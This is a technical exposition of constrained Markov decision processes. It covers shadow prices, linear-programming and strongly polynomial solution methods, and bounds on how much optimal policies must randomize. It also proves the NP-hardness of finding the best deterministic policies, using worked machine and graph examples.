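In the machine, a little more fast running adds 0.55 to the reward for every 0.45 it adds to the cost. One unit of budget therefore buys 0.55/0.45 = 11/9 units of reward, which is the price from the dual. Economists call this a shadow price. In total discounted terms, raising the budget from 1.8 to 2.8 stops raises the best reward from 12.2 to about 13.4. (The price of 1.222 and the normalized reward of 1.22 are nearly equal only by coincidence.)

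This rate does not hold for ever. Write V(b) for the best reward at budget b. For the machine,

V(b) = 1 + (11/9) · b for 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.310,

and V(b) = 1.379 for any larger budget, because the operator is already running fast all the time. Below zero, no policy is feasible.

A third speed, "Medium", shows the general shape. Suppose it earns 1.5 and stops the machine with probability 0.2. Always running at medium speed then earns 1.271 at a cost of 0.153.

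| Budget | Speeds the operator uses | Best reward | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.153 | Slow and medium | From 1.000 to 1.271 | 1.78 |
| Between 0.153 and 0.310 | Medium and fast | From 1.271 to 1.379 | 0.69 |
| Above 0.310 | Fast | 1.379 | 0 |

An optimal policy spends the first units of budget where they add the most reward, so later units add less. V is always concave and piecewise linear because it is the minimum of finitely many linear functions of b, one for each corner of the dual's feasible region. At a budget of 0.18, the three-speed machine earns 1.290 and the budget constraint's dual variable is 0.69. Cutting the budget to 0.10 reduces the reward by 0.112, about twice the dual variable's estimate of 0.08 · 0.69 ≈ 0.055, because most of the cut falls in the steeper segment of V.

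The optimal dual variable is not unique where two segments meet. In the two-speed machine with a budget of exactly 9/29 ≈ 0.310, every value from 0 to 11/9 solves the dual. The upper end is the loss per unit of budget removed, and the lower end is the gain per unit added, for small changes. With a budget of zero, every value of 11/9 or more is optimal. An algorithm that reports one dual solution does not show whether others exist, so that requires a separate check.

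Redundant budgets cause the same difficulty. Suppose two regulators each limit the share of time in Stopped to 0.18. The dual determines only the sum of the two limits' dual variables, which is 11/9, and an algorithm may assign the whole sum to the first limit. Yet relaxing that limit alone gains nothing, because the second still holds.

A price does remain useful far from the budget at which one computed it, as a bound. Budgets enter the dual's objective but not its constraints, so an optimal pair v, λ for one set of budgets b is still feasible for any other set b′. It follows that

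V(b′) ≤ V(b) + Σ λᵢ (b′ᵢ − bᵢ).

*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses this argument mainly to study changes in the starting distribution, but also extends it to changes in the limits. For the two-speed machine with a budget of 0.40, the argument gives an upper bound of 1.489 on the optimal value, which is actually 1.379.

The policy also changes in an orderly way within a segment. Zadorojniy and Shwartz start with an optimal policy and consider any other stationary policy that introduces no new action in any state. They prove that this second policy is also optimal for budgets equal to its own costs, provided it stays within any budget that the first policy left partly unused. The proof reuses the original dual solution. Complementary slackness still holds because the new policy gives positive shares only to pairs that already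 had them.

The machine's operator therefore needs to adjust only one probability. At budget b, the optimal probability of running fast is b / (0.45 · (1 − b)), which is 0.247 for b = 0.10, 0.488 for b = 0.18 and 1 for b = 9/29. Zadorojniy and Shwartz warn that optimal policies do not always change continuously with the parameters, even though the optimal value does here.

### How to solve the program

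The simplex method moves along the edges of the feasible region from corner to corner, improving the objective until no neighbouring corner is better. For the machine, the method can start from "always slow", where the shares are 1, 0 and 0 and the whole budget of 0.18 is unused. The only move is to increase fast running, which the budget limits to 0.40. No further improvement is possible after that, so the method needs only one step.

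Without budgets, each simplex step changes the policy's action in one state. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to better actions, becomes a simplex method if it switches only one state at a time. A budget creates new corners that represent randomized policies, such as the machine's optimum, so this correspondence no longer holds.

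Other methods approach the solution without visiting corners. Many of them need equations, so they usually add to each budget row a slack variable zᵢ ≥ 0 equal to the unused budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that an ε-accurate solution of the version with slack variables gives an ε-accurate policy for the original CMDP.

In a classic result, Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution of a linear program in a series of shrinking ellipsoids, has a worst-case running time polynomial in the number of unknowns, the number of constraints and the number of bits needed to write down the data. A finite CMDP with known transition probabilities, rewards and costs has at most |S|² · |A| probabilities and a few shorter lists of numbers, so an optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time.

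The linear program is often hard to solve because |S| itself is enormous. Suppose twenty machines share one repair crew, so that repairing one delays the others. Together they have 2²⁰ states, about a million, and choosing a speed for every running machine already gives 3²⁰ state-action pairs, about 3.5 billion. If the machines shared only a budget, the program would need just three unknowns per machine, sixty in all, because each machine would have its own flow equations and a single budget row would link them.

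The other obstacle is that the program needs every transition probability, and these may be unknown for a robot or a communication network. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the same two limits for exact dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning uses sampled transitions instead, but its guarantees are weaker. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally match or beat the sampled ones wherever both are possible.

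### Strongly polynomial algorithms

The ellipsoid bound is only "weakly" polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic operations can grow when the data merely have more digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. The University of Washington's *521 lecture 16* calls whether such an algorithm exists for linear programming one of the biggest open questions in the theory, and Steve Smale included the question in a list of 18 problems for mathematics.

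*Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that Ye (2011) and Scherrer (2016) proved policy iteration and Dantzig's rule, a simplex method, strongly polynomial for Markov decision processes without budgets when the discount factor is fixed. When the discount factor may vary, the two algorithms differ sharply in processes where each action has only one possible outcome. Post and Ye proved that Dantzig's rule remains strongly polynomial in these processes for all discount factors, but the 2026 paper shows that Howard's policy iteration, which changes the action in every state it can improve at once, can need exponentially many rounds.

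Zadorojniy, Even and Shwartz (2009) had already used constrained problems in this search. Their paper, *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Controlled Queues*, replaced an ordinary Markov decision process with a continuum of constrained ones. The optimal policies for these trace a path through the deterministic policies, and an optimal policy for the original problem lies on that path. *Strong polynomiality of the Gass-Saaty shadow-vertex pivoting rule for controlled random walks*, by Even and Zadorojniy, later reduced the running time for this special class to the order of |S|³ · |A|².

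For CMDPs in general, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* still listed the question as open in 2020, even with a fixed discount factor. The answer is now yes, because Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. Every finite discounted CMDP is a linear program with |S| · |A| unknowns and |S| + n rows, so the algorithm covers all of them. The discount factor need not be fixed, because it is part of the input. The result does not shrink the program for twenty machines and a repair crew, and the number of operations still grows with |S| and |A|.

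The same release disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path whose number of edges is at most polynomial in the polytope's dimension and number of facets. Huiberts points out that a simplex method restricted to exact corners therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every linear program. This matters little in practice because real implementations slightly perturb the data, and Huiberts and coauthors had already proved that simplex methods with perturbed bounds run in polynomial time.

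The flow equations alone never produce such a polytope. Any deterministic policy can be turned into any other in at most |S| steps by changing one state's action at a time, and each step follows an edge or stays at the same corner. The simplex method may still have trouble finding a short path, because each of its steps must improve the objective. The |S|-step argument does not apply to a CMDP, because the budget constraints cut through the polytope.

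### Approximating infinite state spaces

If the state is a position, a temperature or an unbounded queue length, the program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. One remedy is to solve a finite approximation. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) developed such methods for discounted problems with countably many states and actions. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre describe a scheme for more general spaces that combines the constraints into finitely many, relaxes these from equations to inequalities, and then allows only finitely many unknowns. They note that finding convergent policies is a separate task, even though the optimal values converge.

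In *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Saldi (2018) uses finite models to approximate a constrained problem with a closed and bounded state space. The method assigns every state to its nearest point on a grid, then averages the costs and transition probabilities of the states assigned to each point. If costs and transitions vary continuously and some policy stays strictly below every budget, the finite models' optimal values converge to that of the original model as the grid becomes finer.

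For policies, Saldi needs stronger continuity: a small change in the state or action must change the probability of every set of next states only slightly. Earlier grid methods did not show that the finite model's optimal policy was feasible in the original problem. A policy that just meets the budget on the grid may exceed it in the original problem, but the spare room allows the finite model's budget to be tightened slightly to compensate. Saldi's finite-state models keep the original set of actions, so continuous actions must also be put on a grid to make the linear program finite.

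The size of the grid limits the method. With ten grid points per coordinate, a state with two coordinates requires 100 points, but a robot arm with six joint angles and six joint speeds requires 10¹².

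## Why optimal policies may have to randomize, and how much

Within its budget of 0.18, the machine earns 1.00 under the best deterministic policy, always slow, and 1.22 under the best randomized one. Because the reward is linear, it is highest at an end of the segment of occupancy measures between always slow and always fast. The budget excludes the better end, always fast, so the highest reward is now at the point where the budget cuts the segment. That point lies between the two original ends, so only a policy that uses both speeds can reach it.

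With more states, the budget constraint cuts a polytope whose corners are deterministic policies. The corners that meet the budget remain, and new corners appear where the cut crosses an edge between a policy that meets the budget and one that exceeds it. If the best point is a new corner, the best policy has to combine the policies at the two ends of that edge.

Optimal stationary policies usually have to randomize when a single budget constraint affects the optimum. If the budget's multiplier is positive, complementary slackness implies that every optimal policy has a cost exactly equal to the budget. A finite process has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their costs take only finitely many values, which are 0 and 0.310 for the machine. At any other budget with a positive multiplier, every optimal stationary policy therefore randomizes.

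### At most one extra action per budget

With n budgets, some optimal stationary policy randomizes in at most n states. To prove this, take an optimal corner x of the linear program, which exists because a linear function on a polytope is highest at a corner. Let m be the number of states with x(s) > 0, and suppose that x has more than m + n positive entries. Now look for numbers d(s, a), zero wherever x is zero, that satisfy

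Σₐ d(s′, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ d(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every budget i.

The equation for an unvisited state holds automatically, because no pair with a positive share can lead to that state. This leaves m + n linear equations in more than m + n unknowns. All the constant terms are zero, so there is a nonzero solution d. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of d from x keeps every entry nonnegative, satisfies the flow equations and changes no cost. So x is the midpoint of two other feasible points, which contradicts the assumption that x is a corner.

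A corner therefore has at most m + n positive entries. Each visited state accounts for at least one of them, so at most n remain for additional actions. The policy can use any single action in each unvisited state. Only the budgets that x uses up count toward n, because a small enough change in x cannot exhaust the slack in the others.

The three-speed machine can reach this limit. When the only budget is 0.18 on stops, the operator needs two speeds, medium and fast. Suppose medium speed also requires a scarce lubricant, and a second budget limits it to 30% of the time. The optimal shares are then 0.24 for slow, 0.30 for medium, 0.28 for fast and 0.18 for Stopped, with a reward of 1.25. Both budgets bind, and the operator uses three speeds in Running, two more than a deterministic policy would.

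The bound holds for policies at corners of the polytope, but not every optimal policy is at a corner. If several corners are optimal, their averages are also optimal and may use more actions than the bound allows. An algorithm that approaches the solution through the interior of the polytope can return such an average.

Ross's *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proved the bound for long-run averages in finite unichain processes, where every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class of states. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proved it for discounted problems with countably many states. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) also covers the number of randomizations in finite discounted problems.

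Limiting the number of states in which a policy randomizes does not limit how often it randomizes. The machine has only one such state, but the operator tosses a coin at every visit to it. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that there is also an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary from some step onward. Before that step, the policy adds at most n actions by randomizing and at most n by changing over time.

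The machine's operator needs to randomize only once. Running slow for k steps and fast from then on has a total discounted cost of 0.9ᵏ · 3.10, because the machine is certainly in Running when the fast period starts. This cost is 1.83 for k = 5 and 1.65 for k = 6. The operator can therefore run slow for five steps, run fast at the sixth with probability 0.82, and always run fast after that. The expected cost is then exactly 1.8, or 0.18 in normalized units. Every policy with this cost earns 1.22, because the machine's occupancy measures all lie on one line segment.

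### One toss per visit or one toss per machine

The mixture policy with weights of 0.58 on always fast and 0.42 on always slow reaches the same optimum with one toss before the first step. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, give a short formula for these weights. Suppose a stationary policy with occupancy measure x randomizes in state s. For each action a that it uses there, consider the variant that always takes a in s and otherwise follows the original policy. The weight of this variant in the mixture is

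w(a) = x(s, a) / xₐ(s),

where xₐ(s) is the share of time the variant spends in s. Only this variant ever takes a in s, so its weight times xₐ(s) has to supply the whole share x(s, a). For the machine, w(fast) = 0.40/0.690 = 0.58 and w(slow) = 0.42/1 = 0.42. In the lubricant example, the weights are 0.24 for always slow, 0.354 for always medium and 0.406 for always fast. Altman's book already had an explicit formula for this kind of splitting, but Denardo and colleagues obtain a simpler one.

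If the policy randomizes in several states, their algorithm removes one deterministic policy at a time. It starts with any deterministic policy that uses only actions the original policy uses, and gives it as much weight as possible without exceeding the share of any state-action pair. At least one action then has no share left. The next deterministic policy replaces that action with another one and keeps the rest, and the algorithm repeats this step with the remaining shares. If the original policy has n extra actions, the algorithm produces at most n + 1 deterministic policies. One can order them so that each differs from the next in only one state, if the list may include policies with zero weight.

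Such zero weights can be unavoidable. In an example from Denardo and colleagues, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and stays there for ever, and the policy selects between two actions with a fair coin. Mixing two deterministic policies that disagree in both states, with weight one half each, reproduces the occupancy measure. A policy between them that agrees with one in the first state and with the other in the second has weight zero.

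By the counting bound and splitting, n budgets require a mixture of at most n + 1 deterministic policies. Overlapping budgets can require fewer. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) studies sensors that share a radio channel. Each sensor has a limit on how often it transmits, and their total transmission rate is also limited. Only one sensor can transmit at a time, so the total rate is the sum of the individual rates and the overall limit adds no independent condition. With two sensors and three limits, the mixture needs at most three deterministic policies instead of four.

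Randomizing at each visit and drawing a policy at the start give the same expected reward and cost, but individual runs are very different. With the initial draw, no machine ever changes speed, 42% of machines never break down, and the others have an average total cost of 3.10, far above 1.8. With randomizing at each visit, about a quarter of machines run slow at the first visit and fast at the second.

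The costs of individual runs therefore vary by different amounts, as the standard deviations show:

| How the operator earns 1.22 | Expected total cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 0.488 at every visit to Running | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Always fast with probability 0.58, otherwise always slow | 1.8 | 1.60 |
| Slow for five steps, one toss at the sixth, then fast | 1.8 | 0.36 |

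The policy with a coin toss at the sixth step has the smallest spread because it avoids early breakdowns, which are discounted very little. The CMDP's objective and budget contain only expectations, so the smaller spread does not make this policy preferable.

If an operator tossed all the coins on the first day, wrote down the results and followed the list, the runs would have the same distribution as with a toss at each visit. Denardo and colleagues cite a general theorem that every policy is a random draw among policies that never randomize but may depend on the history. The draw between always fast and always slow gives a different distribution of runs because neither policy ever switches speed, not because the draw happens at the start.

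### Alternating without chance

If only long-run averages matter, a fixed schedule can replace randomization. Suppose the operator of the two-speed machine must keep the long-run share of time in Stopped at or below 0.18. Half of all fast steps lead to a stop, so the best shares are 0.36 for fast, 0.46 for slow and 0.18 for Stopped. The operator can achieve these shares by running fast on 18 of every 41 visits to Running, in any fixed order, since 0.36/0.82 = 18/41.

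For unichain processes with one budget, Ross proved that a round-robin policy of this general type is optimal. Ross also conjectured that a "steering" policy is optimal. A steering policy depends on the whole past but needs essentially no more memory than a deterministic one. For the machine, the operator could track the share of time spent in Stopped so far, and run fast when it is below 0.18 and slow when it is above. Breakdowns then raise the share, and slow running lowers it again.

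Ma and Makowski (1999), in *Steering policies for controlled Markov chains under a recurrence condition*, define steering as switching between two stationary policies so that the average cost of the run itself approaches a target. They prove that this average converges under a condition on how the process returns to certain states. An earlier report, *Steering Policies for Markov Decision Processes Under a Recurrence Condition*, lists flow control and resource allocation among the applications.

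The exact timetable hardly matters because, as Altman and Shwartz showed under their conditions, average costs depend only on how often, in the limit, the policy chooses each action among its visits to each state. An operator who starts with a wrong estimate of the breakdown probability and corrects it later can still reach the optimum, because any finite period has no effect on a long-run average. *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains* (Altman and Shwartz, 1993) proposes switching between whole policies instead of single actions. For the machine, the operator would have to follow the always-fast policy 54% of the time, rather than choose fast on 44% of visits, because the machine spends a third of its time under that policy in Stopped.

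Switching speeds during a run also keeps the average cost within its limit in individual runs. Under the rotation, the steering policy or a coin toss at every visit, the share of time in Stopped approaches 0.18 with probability one. Choosing always fast with probability 0.54 in a single initial draw gives the same expected share, but 54% of machines then spend a third of their time in Stopped in the long run. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* studies the stricter requirement that the long-run average stay within its limit with probability one. In some classes of process, this requirement is equivalent to a limit on the expected average, but in many others the feasible and optimal policies differ.

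*On the empirical state–action frequencies in Markov decision processes under general policies* (2005) shows that in a weakly communicating process, every point of a certain polytope of state-action frequencies is the limit of the frequencies in a single run under some policy. A process is weakly communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy, apart from any states that are transient under every policy.

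Discounting makes it harder to avoid randomizing, because the operator cannot make up for early costs by being careful much later. But the operator can still meet the expected budget exactly without randomizing. Let t be the expected discounted cost the operator intends to incur from the current visit to Running onward, starting at t = 1.8. Running slow leaves t/0.9 for the next visit. Running fast leaves (t − 0.45)/0.855, whether or not the machine breaks down, by the equation for K from the first example. The operator runs slow if t/0.9 is at most 3.10, the largest expected cost of any policy, and otherwise runs fast.

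This rule keeps t between 0 and 3.10, and discounting makes any error after many steps negligible. The resulting schedule is five slow visits, twelve fast ones, one slow one, and so on, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. The schedule is not random, but the operator has to count visits, so it is not a stationary deterministic policy.

A lower discount factor can rule out such schedules. At γ = 0.5, running slow first gives a total cost of at most 0.2, and running fast first gives at least 0.25. If the total budget is 0.22, no deterministic policy can use exactly the whole budget, even if it depends on the full history.

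### Continuous and other infinite models

The mixture bound also holds for many processes with infinitely many states. The reward and the n costs of a policy form a point in n + 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in that space is also a weighted average of at most n + 2 of them. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for very general state spaces, a mixture of at most n + 2 deterministic policies can match any given policy. An optimal point needs at most n + 1, because it lies on the boundary of the attainable set, in a flat part of at most n dimensions.

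In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (2024), Piunovskiy and Zhang prove the n + 1 bound for undiscounted total costs. Their process has a cost-free absorbing state, but some policies may never reach it and so accumulate an infinite occupancy measure. Even if every policy eventually reaches it, there may be no common limit on the expected time, as when an agent that may stop at any step can wait 10 steps, 1,000 or a million. They show that every extreme point with a finite total still comes from a deterministic policy. If costs are nonnegative and policies with infinite totals are not optimal, then under mild further conditions a mixture of at most n + 1 deterministic policies is optimal.

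Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau instead limit the number of actions a policy needs to randomize among in each state. With n expected totals fixed, every extreme point comes from a "chattering" policy of order n + 1. At each step, such a policy follows one of a fixed list of at most n + 1 deterministic policies, chosen with probabilities that depend on the current state. This bound alone does not limit the number of states in which the policy randomizes.

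### When deterministic policies are enough

A model is atomless if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. Suppose the machine has a gauge whose reading varies continuously, is independent from step to step and affects nothing else. If the reading is part of the state, the model is atomless, and the operator can run fast whenever the reading falls in the lowest 48.8% of its distribution. This policy always takes the same action in the same state, and it achieves the same expected reward and cost as choosing at random to run fast with probability 48.8% at every visit.

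The counting argument also shows why randomization can be unnecessary when the continuous part of the state affects rewards and costs. Suppose an optimal policy randomizes on a set of states where it spends a positive share of time. In an atomless model, we can divide this set into n + 1 parts, each with a positive share. Shifting weight slightly between the actions in any part moves the occupancy measure in some direction, and the opposite shift reverses the move. Since there are n + 1 directions and only n costs, some nonzero combination of shifts leaves every cost unchanged. The original occupancy measure therefore lies strictly between two others with the same costs, so it is not an extreme point. Any optimal extreme point must then belong to a deterministic policy.

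The Feinberg–Piunovskiy theorem is stronger. For any policy in an atomless model, including a discounted one, there is a deterministic policy with the same expected reward and costs, even if the rewards and transitions are not continuous. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, use the theorem to replace a randomized optimal policy with a deterministic one (to "purify" it) in problems with unbounded rewards, such as choosing how much wealth to consume and how much to invest. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extend the theorem to more general state spaces. They note that even with a single total, it is not obvious that the values of deterministic policies form a convex set. Changing the action in one group of states also changes how often the process visits the others, so one cannot adjust each group separately.

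The atomless condition is easy to violate. A robot that always starts from the same position has an atom at the start, and it may need to randomize there. A sensor that rounds its readings also creates atoms, because each rounded value has positive probability. Putting a continuous state on a grid to solve the linear program does the same, so the finite model may have a randomized optimum even if the original problem has a deterministic one. Recovering a deterministic policy would require assigning different actions to different states within the same grid cell. If the original process has finitely many states, they cannot be divided this way, and finding the best deterministic policy can be computationally hard.

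## What it costs to insist on deterministic policies

Some operators will not accept a randomized policy, even if it earns more reward. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are easier to predict and implement, and they help multiple agents coordinate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees. Customers may ask who is accountable for the choice, how to explain it, and whether anyone could reproduce it.

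Pseudorandom numbers partly address this objection, because anyone who has the log and the seed, the starting number from which they are generated, can reproduce every decision. But a customer who asks why someone else got a better offer still gets no reason beyond the seed, and other drivers, who do not know the seed, still cannot predict a lane change.

For the machine, giving up randomization lowers the best reward from 1.22 to 1.00. It can also make the best policy much harder to find. With two actions in each of 50 states, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵, and no known method avoids an exponential search in every case. Feinberg proved in *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most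 researchers believe that is impossible.

### From a graph to a decision process

The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a set of vertices joined by one-way edges has a cycle that passes through every vertex exactly once. Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2018), in *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures*, trace the name to William Rowan Hamilton's Icosian Game, in which a player had to visit each of twenty connected cities on a pegboard once and return to the start. Garey and colleagues showed in 1976 that the problem is NP-complete, so any problem that contains it as a special case is NP-hard.

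A graph with N vertices becomes a decision process when each vertex is a state and each outgoing edge is an action that moves the process along that edge with certainty. A deterministic policy assigns one outgoing edge to each vertex. The process starts at a vertex A and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves A. D denotes the unnormalized total discounted reward.

Under a deterministic policy, the process follows a fixed route. If it never returns to A, then D = 1. If it first returns after m steps, it repeats the same loop for ever, and

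D = 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

The loop cannot pass through any vertex twice, because the policy would take the same edge both times and the process would never return to A. The loop therefore contains m different vertices, and m is at most N. Since 1/(1 − γᵐ) falls as m grows and always exceeds 1, D equals 1/(1 − γᴺ) exactly when m = N, that is, when the policy follows a Hamiltonian cycle.

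Two budgets can express this equation. The first gives each departure from A a cost of 1 and limits the total to 1/(1 − γᴺ), and the second negates both the cost and the limit. Some deterministic policy meets both budgets if and only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. With γ = 1/2, the limits are ±2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1), which take only about N binary digits to write, so the translation is fast.

With a single budget, finding a feasible deterministic policy is easy, but finding the best one is still hard. Suppose each departure from A both earns 1 and costs 1, and the only budget is 1/(1 − γᴺ). Loops with fewer than N vertices exceed the budget, and policies that never return to A earn just 1. The best deterministic policy therefore earns more than 1 only if there is a Hamiltonian cycle. As *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) summarizes, finding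 the best deterministic policy is NP-hard in general with one constraint, and finding even a feasible one is NP-hard with two.

### A graph with four vertices

Suppose the edges lead from A to B, from B to A or C, from C to A or D, and from D to A or B. With γ = 1/2, the eight deterministic policies produce four different routes:

| Edges the policy selects | Route | D |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | A, B, A, … | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
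| B to C, C to A | A, B, C, A, … | 8/7 ≈ 1.143 |
| B to C, C to D, D to A | A, B, C, D, A, … | 16/15 ≈ 1.067 |
| B to C, C to D, D to B | A, B, C, D, B, C, D, … | 1 |

The target is 1/(1 − 1/16) = 16/15, and only the Hamiltonian cycle reaches it.

Now remove the edge from D to A. A and D then both lead only to B, so no cycle can pass through every vertex once. The remaining deterministic policies have values of 4/3, 8/7 and 1, and none of them meets both budgets. But a mixture policy does, if it follows the three-vertex loop with probability 7/15 and the route that never returns with probability 8/15:

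7/15 · 8/7 + 8/15 · 1 = 16/15.

A stationary policy can do the same by going from C to A with probability 7/15 at every visit. The probability equals the weight here because both routes reach C at the same steps. Once the operator can randomize, meeting the budgets no longer shows that the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

### Why the same question is easy with randomization

The two budgets together restrict the polytope of occupancy measures to a flat slice. For randomized policies, a linear program can check whether this slice is empty. But a deterministic policy's occupancy measure must be a corner of the original polytope, and the slice can be nonempty yet contain none of these corners.

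Eshragh and colleagues cite a theorem that each corner of the slice corresponds to a policy that either follows a Hamiltonian cycle or randomizes at exactly one vertex. In the second case, one choice at that vertex leads back to the start too soon, and the other leads into a loop that never returns to the start, as at C in the example. Solving a linear program may produce such a randomized corner even if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

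Eshragh and colleagues search for the cycle with a random walk between sets of variables that define the corners. In random graphs, most of these sets belong to randomized corners on average. Extra linear constraints remove many of them when the discount factor is close enough to 1, and in numerical experiments this made the search more efficient. The search can still miss a cycle.

One can also build determinism into the linear program by adding a binary variable d(s, a) for each state-action pair, then requiring that these variables sum to one in each state and that x(s, a) ≤ d(s, a). The resulting mixed-integer linear program gives an exact answer but can take exponential time to solve.

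*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) instead starts from a given deterministic policy and uses its expected cost from each state as the limit there. One way to enforce these limits is to keep only the actions whose immediate cost, plus the discounted expected cost of following the given policy afterwards, stays within the limit. Any combination of these actions costs no more than the given policy from any state, so the remaining problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. However, the method can miss better policies that have a higher cost in one state and a lower cost in another.

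### Approximation in polynomial time

McMahan's 2024 paper studies deterministic policies for processes with a fixed number of steps H. Unlike the policies above, these can depend on the history. With memory, a route can pass through the same vertex twice and still return to A after N steps, so the Hamiltonian proof no longer applies.

The problem is still NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. Suppose a repair crew goes to one of three sites with equal probability and can either make a repair or do nothing. The repairs earn 15, 9 and 9 and cost 9, 6 and 6, and the budget for expected cost is 4. The best randomized policy always makes the first repair and makes the second half the time, for an expected reward of 6.5. The best deterministic policy skips the first repair and makes the other two, for an expected reward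 of 6. Dropping the randomized repair from the first policy would leave 5. Remembering the history would not help, because the crew makes one decision.

McMahan's algorithm reverses the problem and looks for the lowest cost at which a policy can earn a given reward. The reward still required, or "demand", becomes part of the state. In state s with demand v, the agent selects an action a and a demand v(s′) for each possible next state such that

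r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

For the repair crew, a demand of 6 can become demands of 0, 9 and 9 at the three sites, at an expected cost of 4. The next higher reward a deterministic policy can reach is 8, but its cost of 5 exceeds the budget, so 6 is the most a deterministic policy can achieve.

There can be exponentially many demands and ways to divide them. The algorithm therefore rounds demands down to a grid and divides them among the next states one at a time, rounding the running totals too. Rounding a demand down makes it easier to meet and never raises the lowest cost of meeting it, so the final policy never exceeds the budget and gives up only some reward.

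The algorithm finds a feasible deterministic policy that earns at least V\* − ε, where V\* is the best reward of any such policy, or correctly reports that none exists. A faster version runs in time proportional to H⁵ |S|⁴ |A| r²/ε², where r is the largest absolute reward. This is polynomial only if r is not too large compared with the size of the problem. If all rewards are nonnegative, a different grid guarantees at least (1 − ε)V\*, and the running time depends on the largest reward only through its logarithm. McMahan notes that some such assumption is necessary, because the knapsack problem with unbounded values has no efficient approximation with a fixed absolute error.

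This guarantee depends on allowing policies to use memory. In the earlier graph with a single budget and γ = 1 − 1/N, for large N, the best deterministic stationary policy earns about 1.58 if there is a Hamiltonian cycle and at most 1 otherwise. An algorithm that found such a policy within 0.2 of the best, without exceeding the budget, would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

The 2024 method handles one constraint at a time. The constraint can be a budget on expected cost, on the total cost of every possible run, or on the running total at every step of every possible run. The method does not cover chance constraints, which limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. Finding even a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard under a chance constraint, or under two of the other constraints together.

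For discounted problems, McMahan cuts the process off once later rewards are negligible. This assumes that a zero-cost action is always available, so that the policy can avoid further costs after the cutoff. The machine has no such action in Stopped, where every step costs 1. This is harmless in practice because if the operator runs slow after the cutoff, at most one more stop can follow, and its discounted cost is tiny.

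McMahan's 2025 paper extends the approach to several constraints, including chance constraints and combinations of different types. This time the agent divides the remaining budget among the next states, and the algorithm rounds costs instead of rewards. The policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one but may exceed each budget by ε. No polynomial-time method can always avoid some excess unless P = NP, because even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The running time is polynomial only for a fixed number of constraints.

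### Limits after every history

Even randomized stationary policies are hard to optimize in Gan and Mandal's subprocess-constrained processes, which limit the remaining cost after every history. The proof starts from logical formulas with clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄". For any fraction β between 7/8 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which no assignment of true and false satisfies more than a fraction β of the clauses.

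The process first moves to a random clause. The agent then selects one of the clause's three terms, which leads to the state for that term's variable, or stops with no reward. In the variable's state, the agent can take an action with reward 1 and cost 1, or one with no reward or cost. Selecting a term without "not" also gives a reward of γ and adds a cost of γ before the agent reaches the variable's state. The limit on remaining cost when the agent selects a term is γ, so it can select a term without "not" only if it never takes the costly action at that variable. A term with "not" gives a reward only if the agent takes the costly action.

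A stationary policy must treat a variable the same way no matter which clause led to it, so its choices assign true or false to each variable. If the assignment satisfies every clause, the policy earns γ³. If no assignment satisfies more than a fraction β of the clauses, no feasible stationary policy earns more than βγ³, and allowing small constraint violations raises this bound only slightly. For a fixed γ, the gap between the two cases does not shrink as the formula grows, so even an approximate solution would distinguish them.

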